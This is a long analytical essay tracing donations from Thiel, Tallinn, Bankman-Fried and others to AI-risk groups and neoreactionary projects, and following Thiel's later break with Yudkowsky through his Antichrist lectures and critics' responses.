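Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer, is the hardest case. He clearly funded AI-risk work through his gifts to MIRI. In the second half of 2022 he was also the named source of a $482,000 grant to Pronatalist.org, a project of the American couple Malcolm and Simone Collins. Pronatalists want people to have more children, and the Collinses expect civilisation to collapse if people don't.

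The figure comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). The fund runs grant rounds for wealthy donors, and Tallinn was the only donor in this one. Six advisers each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant at each level of funding, then revised their estimates after talking to one another. Tallinn specified how much to defer to each adviser. Software combined these numbers into a set of grants, and he could make final changes.

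The fund says this method favours projects that excite at least one adviser over projects that all of them merely like, so one enthusiastic adviser may have been enough to get the Collinses their money. However, Tallinn made the final decision, and none of the six advisers used their right to publicly disown a grant.

The pronatalists' grant was the sixth largest of the round's 28 listed grants and made up 5% of their total of about $9.5 million. The Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, was to get $2,179,000. The list also includes $437,000 for the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting methods, and $68,000 for the Unite America Institute, which works on election reform. Tallinn was therefore giving slightly more to improve elections than to the Collinses, which suggests that he did not oppose democracy.

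Tallinn probably paid the grant, though the fund warns that some of its listed grants might fall through for practical reasons. Karpf writes in *Keeping Up with the Collinses* that Tallinn donated nearly half a million dollars in 2022, but Karpf may be relying on the same list. He argues that $500,000 for a technology billionaire is like $50 for anyone else, and that it "signals support without demonstrating deep commitment". The comparison is fair given Tallinn's wealth, but it is less convincing given his other donations, because the grant was equal to 30% of all the donations MIRI lists under his own name.

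The best evidence on whether Simone and Malcolm Collins are reactionaries is their own slide deck, *The Next Empire*. It proposes a city-state under one "Executor (dictator)", who would have full control of its laws. Three officials called Wards would have to agree unanimously on the Executor every four years, and any two of them could dismiss him at any time. Past Executors would elect one Ward, and citizens would elect the other two with unequal votes.

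For the Ward of the Present, a citizen's vote would be weighted by the tax she had paid minus what the state had spent on her. Someone who had paid $60,000 and received $20,000 in services would have a weight of 40,000. A government employee's salary would count as money spent on him, just as welfare would. For the Ward of the Future, the weight would be the net contribution of all the citizens a person had brought to the state, plus half that of anyone those people brought. A mother of two grown children with 40,000 each would have 80,000, and half of her grandchildren's net contributions would be added to that. AI systems and companies would count as citizens too, so a programmer could gain voting weight by writing a productive AI. People who took out more than they put in, other than state workers, would form a separate class, and the Executor would decide what that meant for them.

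This is much closer to Yarvin's neocameralism than anything Patri Friedman proposed for seasteads, with taxpayers replacing Yarvin's shareholders and Wards replacing his board. The main difference is that the Collinses' voters would live in the state. The richest residents could remove an Executor they disliked within hours, while the poorest would have no say.

The deck is poor evidence of what Tallinn was supporting. According to a news report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the couple made it the year after his grant, for a man posing as a wealthy donor, so they may have written what they thought he wanted to read. Tallinn's money was for Pronatalist.org, which campaigns on birth rates, a concern that people can hold without supporting dictatorship.

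The same problem of dates affects most of what is known about the couple's far-right contacts. In September 2023 Malcolm Collins told a reporter for *Breed or Die*, an undercover investigation by HOPE not hate, that "in truth, we do target the elites unfortunately". He later said he had been describing a marketing strategy. In November 2023 the couple spoke at a conference in Texas organised by Kevin Dolan, a far-right Mormon activist. Jared Taylor, a white nationalist, was in the audience. Malcolm said he had not known Taylor would come, and added that nobody can argue racists out of their views by avoiding them. The Collinses have recommended a book by Edward Dutton, who claims that black pupils do worse at school for genetic reasons. They later said they regretted the recommendation. They deny any link between their work and the far right, and one episode of their podcast has a title dismissing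 scientific racism as something for "midwits".

Pronatalist.org is best classed as reactionary-adjacent. Its founders have since designed a state that resembles Yarvin's proposals, but Tallinn did not fund that project. He therefore counts as having funded both sides only if reactionary-adjacent projects are included, and assuming the grant was paid. Simone Collins, one of the founders, also has a weak connection to Thiel, as she was managing director of Dialog, a private networking society he set up. No payments from Thiel to the couple's foundation were found.

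### Buterin, Musk and Altman

Vitalik Buterin has given money to MIRI and, according to VICE World News, gave $25 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. No payments from him to a neoreactionary or adjacent project were found. His Thiel Fellowship does not count as funding either side, because he received that money from Thiel.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021. Like the Collinses, he is an outspoken pronatalist, and he wrote on X in 2022 that civilisation would "die with a whimper in adult diapers" if birth rates kept falling. No payments were found from Musk to the couple, to Yarvin or to a private-city venture.

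Musk put more than $250 million into the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump, whose running mate was the reactionary-adjacent J.D. Vance. Counting Musk as a patron of neoreaction for this would mean counting every large donor to the Republican ticket, including people who had never heard of Yarvin. It makes more sense to leave him out, though a very loose reading would include him.

Altman may not have funded either side. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Musk and others, partly out of worry about where AI was heading. But OpenAI's purpose is to build advanced AI and spread the benefits, so it is not an AI-risk organisation in the sense used here. We found no gifts from Altman to any organisation that is, and he is not on MIRI's list.

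On the neoreactionary side, CoinDesk names a firm called Apollo Projects among the investors in Praxis's 2022 round. Altman and his brothers have run a fund with that name. If it is the same fund, he has an indirect stake in Praxis, but CoinDesk does not connect him with the firm. The Block also lists Max Novendstern, who co-founded the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin with Altman, as a later investor in Praxis, but this is not evidence that Altman invested. Altman was also president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, but Tlon turned down the programme's offer, so Y Combinator did not invest, regardless of who made the offer.

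### The Future of Life Institute and Nya Dagbladet

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk organisation whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, told the far-right Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet that it would get $100,000.

Expo, an anti-racist magazine in Stockholm, broke the story and describes Nya Dagbladet as pro-Nazi. Nya Dagbladet's editor, Markus Andersson, once held a leading position in the National Democrats, a defunct extreme-right party. On Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, he published an editorial disputing that the Nazis killed six million Jews. Before the 2022 Swedish election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group. The site also supports "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories.

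Andersson and his colleagues were setting up a foundation "to promote independent journalism", which held its first meeting on August 1, 2022. It had about $9,500, which the county official handling the registration doubted was enough. In early September Andersson replied that an American foundation had approved $100,000. As proof he supplied a letter signed by Tegmark, which promised payment as soon as Andersson's foundation was registered. The county would not count money that had not arrived, but it registered the foundation anyway on October 20. The letter was by then in the public record, where Expo later found it.

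Expo emailed Tegmark questions on December 15. He answered, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." When the magazine showed him his own letter, he stopped replying. Anthony Aguirre, a board member, wrote three days later that the institute had paid nothing and did not plan to. Just before Christmas, the institute's lawyers added that the institute had made this decision before Expo contacted it. Expo published its article on January 13, 2023.

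Five days later, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), which sets out seven steps for making a grant. The staff receive a proposal, vet it, decide that they intend to fund it and tell the applicant so. They then investigate the applicant further, send a binding contract and pay. The institute told Nya Dagbladet in August that it intended to fund its proposal, then rejected the proposal in November during the further investigation. According to the statement, the letter only expressed an intention, and the institute never offered a contract. The institute and Expo agree that Nya Dagbladet received nothing.

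The institute said it had taken the newspaper for a right-of-centre publication critical of the establishment. It liked Nya Dagbladet's opposition to stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden, since nuclear war is one of the institute's concerns. Tegmark told VICE World News that the newspaper had played down its extremism, and that people now use such labels so freely that he had not taken the accusations at face value. Then the institute found an endorsement of ethnopluralism. "Our due diligence worked, but not as early as it should have," the institute concluded in its statement, and promised to examine unfamiliar applicants more closely.

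Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet, which also linked to his podcast. The institute said that the newspaper had never paid him and that the proposal contained no money for him. Shapiro would not tell Expo whether he had helped to put the two organisations in touch. This is the most important unanswered question, because an introduction from a brother would explain why the vetting was so light.

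The rest of the institute's account is believable, except for Tegmark's first reply to Expo. Registration in October met the only condition in Tegmark's letter, yet no money had gone to Sweden by mid-December. That fits a rejection in November, before any journalist had asked, although the institute has published no document to prove the date. In his first reply to Expo, however, Tegmark flatly denied approving anything, which was misleading at best because he had told Andersson in writing that the money was coming.

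Effective altruists argued about the affair at length on their online forum. In the thread *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, a Centre for Effective Altruism employee, commenting in a personal capacity, suspected that the fifth step normally covers formalities, such as whether a payment is legal. The commenter reasoned that often announcing grants and then withdrawing them would cause a lot of trouble for everyone, so something had probably gone badly wrong in this case. Others thought the critics owed the institute an apology. Within hours of Expo's article, Shakeel Hashim, the centre's head of communications, had called the news "absolutely horrifying" if true. He apologised for demanding an answer so quickly, but still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far.

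The affair suggests that a well-funded charity can be careless with $100,000, but it doesn't make the institute or its donors funders of both sides. The institute paid nothing, and Nya Dagbladet's racial nationalism differs from Yarvin's plan for corporate states. Tegmark also said that Musk has no part in choosing grants and that none of his money would have gone to the newspaper.

### The count

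| Candidate | AI-risk side | Neoreactionary or adjacent side | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | $1,627,000 to MIRI through his foundation | Tlon, through Founders Fund; Seasteading Institute; Pronomos | Yes | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen | None found | Tlon, through Andreessen Horowitz; Pronomos | No | No |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | $132,226 to MIRI through Alameda | Praxis, through Alameda; amount unknown | No | Yes |
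| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 to MIRI | $482,000 listed for Pronatalist.org | No | Yes |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 to MIRI; $25 million to the Future of Life Institute | None found | No | No |
| Elon Musk | $14 million to the Future of Life Institute | None found, apart from support for the Trump–Vance ticket | No | No, unless the ticket counts |
| Sam Altman | None found | None found; possible link to Praxis through Apollo Projects | No | No |
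| Future of Life Institute | $412,252 to MIRI | None: $100,000 promised to Nya Dagbladet, nothing paid | No | No |

On a strict reading, only Thiel funded both sides. On a loose reading, Bankman-Fried and Tallinn also did, but their cases are much weaker. Bankman-Fried's firm bought part of a company whose politics are in dispute, and Tallinn backed a campaign about birth rates. Of the three, only Thiel paid for Yarvin's own work. Srinivasan, the Winklevoss twins and Roger Ver also put money into Praxis or Pronomos, but we found no gifts from any of them to AI-risk organisations.

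Starting from MIRI's donors instead gives a similar result. Twelve named donors have each given it at least $500,000. No payments to a strictly neoreactionary project were found from any of them except the Thiel Foundation.

Three of the twelve donors are connected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given MIRI $3.4 million, started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. That money had come from Tallinn. If these three count as one donor, ten remain, and Thiel and Tallinn are the only two with even a loose link to reactionary projects.

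The other eight are Open Philanthropy, Buterin, the Long-Term Future Fund, Jed McCaleb, Loren Merritt, Edwin Evans, Richard Schwall and Blake Borgeson. Together they have given about $25.4 million, or 77% of the money from this group. Tallinn and the two related organisations account for 18%, and Thiel's foundation for 5%. Scott Siskind, one of the smaller donors, gave $45,500. Under the name Scott Alexander, he wrote the essay accusing Yarvin of selling out.

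"None found" is more reliable for some of these donors than for others. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and reporters have looked into Buterin's and Musk's money for years. Hardly anyone has had a reason to investigate Merritt, who is known for writing video software, and he has no duty to disclose his private gifts. No one outside MIRI can check what else its three large anonymous donors have funded.

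## Thiel's break with the people he had funded

Thiel made his last pledge to the Singularity Institute in December 2014 and gave no public reason for stopping. Within eleven years he was telling audiences that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was helping to clear the way for the Antichrist. Any agreement about AI behind the grants had ended by then, and how the two men fell out is some evidence of how much they had agreed on at first.

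### The Oxford speech

Thiel gave his account of the break in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. According to the transcript in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalled that people were broadly hopeful about AI when he first got involved, about twenty years earlier, and that the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology". By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and it had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp", after the festival in the Nevada desert. He thought they had gone from transhumanists to something like Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

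This is a poor description of the institute he began funding in 2005, which had put safety ahead of speed four years earlier. Thiel partly admitted this in the same speech. He remembered people saying, in about 2003, that a computer as clever as a human would be dangerous and that they would have to work very hard to make it "friendly", Yudkowsky's word.

Still, Thiel's impression is understandable. The institute meant to build a superhuman AI itself, and it hosted optimists such as Ray Kurzweil at its Summits. A donor who went to the conferences but didn't read the papers could have thought he was funding faster progress.

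It is harder to tell what his complaint about 2015 referred to. The institute had just shifted from conferences towards technical research and was not campaigning to slow AI down. Thiel may have been thinking of the social scene around it, but he gave no examples.

Thiel said his suspicion was confirmed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky published a post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI goals that people can live with) and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel took this as surrender, but Yudkowsky also told readers to keep working. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 adds as much dignity as doubling odds of 1 to 10.

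Two months after the Oxford speech, in a March 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on training the largest AI systems and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Thiel was wrong about the institute he had funded, and probably about 2015, but right about where Yudkowsky's views were heading.

### "Winning the arguments"

That November, according to Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, Thiel warned Altman over dinner in Los Angeles that Yudkowsky had programmed half the people at OpenAI to believe in his ideas. Days later the company's board dismissed Altman, who was back within a week. The board complained that he had not been candid with it, and did not accuse him of building AI too fast. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. That makes Thiel's claim doubtful, although many of them also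 had valuable shares to protect.

Thiel has also called Yudkowsky "black-pilled and Luddite". "Black-pilled" is internet slang for having decided that everything is hopeless. The two labels are somewhat inconsistent, since someone without hope would have little reason to campaign for a ban.

Thiel sounded much friendlier in August 2024, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the frightening story about AI was far more compelling than the hopeful one, and that effective altruists were "winning the arguments". He also thought nuclear power had stalled because countries that can build reactors are a step closer to building bombs, which had scared people off the whole technology. He evidently believed that fear could stop AI too.

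Some rationalists were pleased by Thiel's remark that effective altruists were winning the debate about AI, but he had not taken their side. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, recorded on October 8, 2024, he said he was "not on the Luddite side". He thought effective altruists were winning a modest argument, that AI has many dangerous uses and people should be careful because nobody quite knows how it will work. He gave the example of a drone whose link to its human operator can be jammed by an enemy, which gives armies a reason to let the drone make its own decisions.

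In the same answer, Thiel dismissed the idea of a godlike intelligence as "futuristic transhumanist nonsense". The Singularity Institute worried about an AI far cleverer than people, and Yudkowsky had been arguing for caution on those grounds since 2001. Thiel rejected that argument, though he had accepted a case for caution about weapons.

### From catastrophe to world government

The Hoover interview also contains most of the reasoning behind Thiel's later lectures on the Antichrist. Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI could each cause a catastrophe. He complains that most people who worry about these dangers worry about only one, and he would like to shut them all in a room until they agreed on priorities. He would then add totalitarian world government to the list.

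Thiel thinks every other danger on the list pushes people towards a totalitarian world government. If one country bans a technology, another can still develop it, so the obvious remedy is an authority strong enough to stop everybody. He says such a government could never be reversed, presumably because nobody would be left outside to resist it. He had said much the same in 2007, while he was funding the institute.

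Thiel put this argument in theological terms in four lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in September and October 2025. They were off the record, but recordings soon reached the press. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he cited Matthew's gospel for the idea that the Antichrist will win power by constantly talking about Armageddon, and Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians for the idea that he will promise "peace and safety". In his account, frightened people will hand their freedom to a world state, and the Antichrist will take over that state.

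Thiel said in the opening lecture that the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century but is now "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that he added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he called these two and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they wanted a world government to stop science. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought Yudkowsky's worries to a wide readership.

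According to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, Thiel argued that the Antichrist would be a youthful conqueror who rose to power at about 33, the age at which Jesus died. By that standard, Yudkowsky, who was 46, was too old for the role and could be little more than a legionnaire, or follower.

Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, adds a fourth name, Marc Andreessen, to Thiel's lesser antichrists, apparently through a misunderstanding. Andreessen would be a very strange choice, because he opposes AI regulation as firmly as Thiel does. The passages Michaelson quotes from the tapes name only the other three, as do the accounts in Reason and The Nerd Reich, whose writers had the recordings or transcripts. In the extracts published by The Guardian, Thiel mentioned Andreessen only to rule him out, joking that the Antichrist is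 popular.

### Objections and Yudkowsky's reply

Thiel's account of what the three legionnaires want is partly right at best. Bostrom fits it most closely. In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he considered whether some future inventions would be so destructive that only worldwide policing could keep people safe. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology. In a 2025 Atlantic article quoted by Gizmodo, he called for an international treaty to end the race for superintelligence and rein in all the companies at once. Thunberg spends much of her time telling politicians to listen to scientists.

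A treaty is also very different from a world government. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections, yet they remain separate countries. Thiel could answer that AI would need far more intrusive inspection than uranium does, since computers are everywhere. The airstrikes Yudkowsky proposes would also require some powerful states to coerce weaker ones. But these objections concern how to write and enforce a treaty, and Thiel's theory hardly allows for that debate.

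Nobody could undo human extinction, so permanence can't make a world state uniquely bad, as Thiel argues it does. People might also be able to undo a world state, since they have overthrown governments before.

Michaelson objects to the theology. He points out that in the letter to the Thessalonians, it is complacent people, not the Antichrist, who say "peace and safety" just before disaster strikes them, while the righteous see the disaster coming. On this reading, the passage suits Yudkowsky better than Thiel.

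The most common criticism is that the theory suits Thiel's business interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. He adds that nobody can discuss AI rules in good faith with someone who thinks the rules' supporters serve the Antichrist. The suspicion is reasonable, since Thiel co-founded the surveillance company Palantir and complained in the lectures that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". But he was warning about a world state in 2007, three years before he invested in DeepMind, so he did not invent the argument to protect his AI shares. His admission that governments had partly co-opted both PayPal and Palantir also counts against the criticism.

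Yudkowsky, an atheist, replied drily in The Washington Post that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views "compatible with conventional Christian belief". His reply did not address the argument about world government.

His Atlantic article has a better answer, although he did not write it for Thiel. He says that nobody has enough control, with current technology, over how a smart AI would turn out. If he is right, building one first would not help free countries.

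### Rome, the essays and the pope

Thiel took the lectures abroad in 2026, to Paris in January and to Rome in March. He spoke privately in Rome, but Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026) reports that the visit made the Antichrist a viral topic in the Italian media. Tuddenham's *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026) reports that Catholic commentators and Italian politicians objected to his ideas.

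Thiel has also set out the theory in two essays written with Sam Wolfe for First Things, an American journal read by conservative Catholics. The first was "Voyages to the End of the World". The second, which Lichtenberg discussed in July 2026, draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who brings peace and wins the world's affection and then its obedience. Thiel and Wolfe imagine a modern version who talks about safety and ethics, harmonises regulations across borders and uses the risk of catastrophe to justify sweeping powers. They give the "World Ethos" project of the Catholic theologian Hans Küng as a real example of such thinking. Küng hoped that dialogue between religions would produce a shared morality and then peace.

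The essays treat Yudkowsky's side more gently than the word "legionnaires" suggests. In Lichtenberg's account of the theory, climate activists and AI safety researchers do not know whom they are serving. They want treaties and pauses for their own reasons, but a future tyrant could use the institutions they create. This is a more respectable argument, since people often build institutions that somebody worse inherits, and it applies equally to Palantir's software.

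From the summer, Thiel's main target was Pope Leo XIV, who had published an encyclical on AI in May. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that on June 30 Thiel accused the pope of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. He seems to think Western rules would slow only the West. He repeated the attack in Berlin on September 24, according to *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* (Hale, 2026), a newsletter post by an admirer of the pope. Thiel even worries about J.D. Vance, whose Senate campaign he funded. In the San Francisco lectures, he had called Vance "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would quarrel more.

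Four days after Berlin, Thiel began another series in Nashville. Tuddenham, citing recordings obtained by Politico, reports his claim that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He had told Altman nearly the same thing in 2023, but now he blamed a whole movement. The series ran for four Mondays, ending on October 19, and is his latest known statement on the subject. Motycka, who sat through about six hours, complained in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that Thiel never got to the point. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, suggested that Thiel himself was a good candidate for the Antichrist, given his wealth, his influence and his technology for watching citizens.

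### Where the money went instead

Thiel and other backers pledged money to OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit in December 2015, a year after his last pledge to the Singularity Institute. Founders Fund bought OpenAI shares in 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named Founders Fund as a co-leader of a $30 billion investment round.

The Anthropic investment is odd given Thiel's view that effective altruists have brainwashed the industry, because the company has had close ties to that movement since it began. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down deliberately so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed him, according to Tuddenham. Thiel's firm therefore owns part of a company whose head is asking for roughly what Thiel fears. The partners presumably expected to make money. Buying the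 shares doesn't make Thiel a believer in AI safety, just as the stake in Tlon doesn't make him a monarchist.

### Who changed

Thiel may always have wanted faster AI and misjudged the institute, or he and Yudkowsky may both have changed their minds. The table compares their views at the time of the grants with their more recent statements.

| | Thiel, 2007 | Thiel, 2023–2026 | The institute, 2005–2010 | Yudkowsky, since 2023 |
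|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI dangerous? | Yes, but regulators worry him more | Yes, mainly as a weapon | Yes, it could kill everyone | Yes, it very probably will |
| What should people do? | Speed up, so that free countries get there first | Avoid slowing down | Build a safe AI before someone builds an unsafe one | Stop |
| Could a worldwide ban work? | Only under a totalitarian world state | Only under a world state, which might be the Antichrist's | Probably not | It has to |

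Thiel's opinions have barely changed. He is much ruder about the people who disagree with him, and he now draws on the Bible, but his argument about world government is the one he made at the 2007 Summit. Yudkowsky has not changed his mind about the danger either, but he gave up the plan to build a safe AI first because he came to think that nobody knew how. The remaining option was a treaty, which he had once thought unenforceable.

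Yudkowsky's views changed more than Thiel's, and Thiel had only partly misjudged the institute. He knew in 2007 that it worried about dangerous AI, but he could overlook their disagreement about speed while he and Yudkowsky both wanted well-meaning people to build AI first. Once Yudkowsky decided that nobody should build it, they had very little left in common. Thiel's remarks about "accelerationist utopian" technology look like a later attempt to simplify the story.

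The grants ended about eight years before Yudkowsky called for a halt to AI development, so the quarrel does not explain why they stopped. Thiel may have stopped giving because he prefers neglected causes. By the end of 2015, Musk had made his first gift to the Future of Life Institute and some of the richest people in technology had pledged money to OpenAI, so AI safety was no longer neglected. Thiel has never given this as his reason, but it fits the timing better than the quarrel does.

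## What critics conclude from the shared funding, and the replies

Many critics link the Singularity Institute and neoreaction through Thiel, who funded both, even though he now counts Yudkowsky among the servants of the Antichrist. Some say he backed both because they served his political vision. Others say his money shaped what the recipients did, or that people and ideas passed from one group to the other through his circle. The most ambitious critics trace both groups to a single older ideology. Of these claims, only the one that his money shaped the recipients really depends on the funding.

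### One political vision

The accusation dates from The Baffler's *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich*, a 2014 essay by Corey Pein. His former editor calls it one of the earliest exposés of neoreaction in The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley*. Pein wrote that Thiel "sees corporations as the governments of the future" and capitalists like himself as the kings. He mentioned the money for Tlon and seasteading, but his main evidence was Thiel's own words, which are the right evidence for a claim about Thiel's vision. He quoted the 2009 essay on freedom and democracy and the 2012 lecture on start-ups as monarchies, and detected "a whiff of something Moldbuggy".

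Pein read too much into Thiel's words. He asked whether Thiel thinks a dictatorial approach would also suit society at large and admitted that Thiel "doesn't say so" in the lecture, but in the next paragraph he declared Thiel's view clear. He also quoted Thiel's remark that the fate of the world may depend on one person who builds "the machinery of freedom", and took it as contempt for ordinary people. But the phrase is the title of a 1973 anarchist book by David Friedman, whose son Patri had written the essay Thiel was answering, so Thiel was probably complimenting the family.

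Pein conceded that Thiel had never publicly endorsed neoreaction. In 2017 Pein added that he had not outright accused Thiel of "plotting some kind of monarchist coup", so Thiel, in his retort about a "full-on conspiracy theory", was answering a stronger charge than Pein had made. Pein argued that Thiel agreed with Yarvin. Neither article mentions the Singularity Institute, which later critics brought into the argument.

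The philosopher Yuk Hui draws on older evidence in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (e-flux, 2017), starting with Thiel's contribution to a 2004 conference on René Girard. Thiel argued that the attacks of September 11, 2001 marked the failure of the Enlightenment's heritage, and that the West had been left vulnerable by democracy and equality and needed a new political theory. Hui goes on to describe Thiel as a king and Yarvin and Land as his knights.

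That paper is better evidence of a political vision than any payment could be. Thiel wrote it about a year before his first gift to the institute and three years before Yarvin started his blog, so his doubts about democracy came before both. But this also means he didn't get those doubts from Yarvin. The paper's argument is about terrorism, which doesn't explain why he would fund AI research, and in 2007 he gave quite different reasons for doing so.

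Reason's *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?* (2020) describes the connection between Yarvin and Thiel more carefully, as "friendship, venture capital, and at least some ideological affinity". Each of the three needs its own evidence. Thiel's essays, for example, could be evidence of ideological affinity even if Founders Fund had never invested in Tlon.

Third Bit (2026) extends the charge to technology billionaires in general, claiming that they want to "restore a hierarchy in which their own power is unchallenged". This may be true of some of them, but it is too broad to explain Thiel's choices, since there are many more effective ways to gain power than funding a small AI-risk nonprofit.

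### Money that steered the recipients

The newsletter Ecstatic Integration credits Thiel himself with planting the ideas, and says "We are all in Thiel's world". Its example is the idea that an authoritarian chief executive should run America like a corporation, which it traces to Yarvin, a thinker Thiel "funded over a decade ago".

Yarvin described the state as a business in 2007, six years before Founders Fund invested in his software, so the investment could not have prompted the idea. If the money affected his political writing at all, it may have led him to write less, because he now had a company to run. By 2017 Pein was calling Yarvin's blog "moribund".

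Pein had suggested a more plausible mechanism in 2014. He cited the Koch brothers, industrialists who spent decades funding libertarian and conservative groups, as proof that large sums of money can give crazy ideas political power. But the Kochs funded think tanks and campaigners, while Tlon was writing an operating system. The comparison fits Thiel's 2022 donations in support of Vance much better, though Vance has endorsed only part of Yarvin's programme.

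The same investments appear in Black's account of Yarvin influencing Thiel and Andreessen, so the investments could fit with influence in either direction, or with none.

In the case of the Singularity Institute, critics usually make the milder claim that Thiel made Yudkowsky well known. Gizmodo calls him "at least partially, responsible for Yudkowsky's career", which is fair. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, however, gets the dates wrong. The guide is an online summary of a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. According to its timeline, Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with more than $1.6 million from Thiel. Thiel actually began funding it more than five years later and paid that sum over about a decade. A reader who trusted the timeline would think Thiel had paid to create the institute, and might reasonably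 infer that he chose its aims.

The guide makes a similar mistake about another donor. It lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but according to the explanation underneath, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose executive director advises xAI. This mistake is easy to make in a chart that shows only names and sums.

The institute also didn't do what Thiel wanted, which suggests that any attempt he made to direct it failed. He wanted AI developed faster, while the institute put safety first and its founder later campaigned for a worldwide ban.

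Michael Vassar, who ran the institute for part of the time when Thiel was funding it, described its purpose in an October 2025 conversation with Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the rationalists. The rationalist writer Zack Davis published a transcript. Pointing to a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, Vassar said that everybody's goal "all the time" had been to make people pay attention to a few short, intuitive arguments. His account is too simple, since the institute of those years also hoped to build a superhuman AI, but when its plans changed, they moved away from Thiel's.

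The claim that Thiel steered the institute needs evidence beyond the grants, such as a condition in a grant letter or a project that the institute dropped after he complained. No such evidence has come to light. If his money kept the institute open in lean years, he is partly responsible for its survival but not for its opinions.

### People and ideas passing between the groups

The network claim reached its widest audience in February 2021 with *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (Metz, 2021). Metz presented Slate Star Codex, the blog Scott Alexander wrote before Astral Codex Ten, as a way to understand how technology leaders think. He reported that Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's institute and had invested in Yarvin's company, but he did not state what followed from that.

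Boing Boing took the links between technology leaders and the far right seriously but complained that Metz relied on implication, and called his decision to put the blog at the heart of that culture "tenuous". In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) took Metz's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, and cheerfully agreed. He wrote that some people who are taught to think for themselves might think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk.

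Aaronson's reply is too easy, because it would excuse any community whatever its members came to believe. It matters how many of them went on to something worse. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, fewer than 1% of respondents identified as neoreactionary, though the survey would have missed people who had already left for neoreactionary blogs.

According to Davis, Metz said in August 2025 that he could "recognize what someone is going to do based on their proximity to that ideology", meaning rationalism. Davis treated this as a prediction and asked by email which traits Metz had in mind. Metz thanked him and proposed a group discussion. The prediction would be interesting if Metz could name the traits in advance and count how often he was right.

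Davis also has a rival explanation for Yudkowsky's influence. Ray Kurzweil was more famous and promised much the same wonders, but he never attracted a comparable movement. Davis thinks Yudkowsky did because he wrote about probability and reasoning in a way that seemed credible to people already used to scientific and technical language. Both men appeared at the Summits of an institute that Thiel was funding, so Thiel's money can't explain why only Yudkowsky attracted such a movement.

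The fullest recent portrait of the network is Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), written after the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought press attention to the risk of human extinction. Duncan accuses the rationalists of fostering race science and "an affection for autocracy", among other things, but says they are "not a secret society". Much of his evidence is social. In December 2025, for example, nearly 500 people, many of them employees of AI organisations, filled a Berkeley music hall for a ceremony about the possible end of humanity. Its organiser, Raymond Arnold, also helps run LessWrong and the conference campus where the community meets. Duncan adds that the community's marriages and feuds are closely connected with the organisations that now ask for the public's trust.

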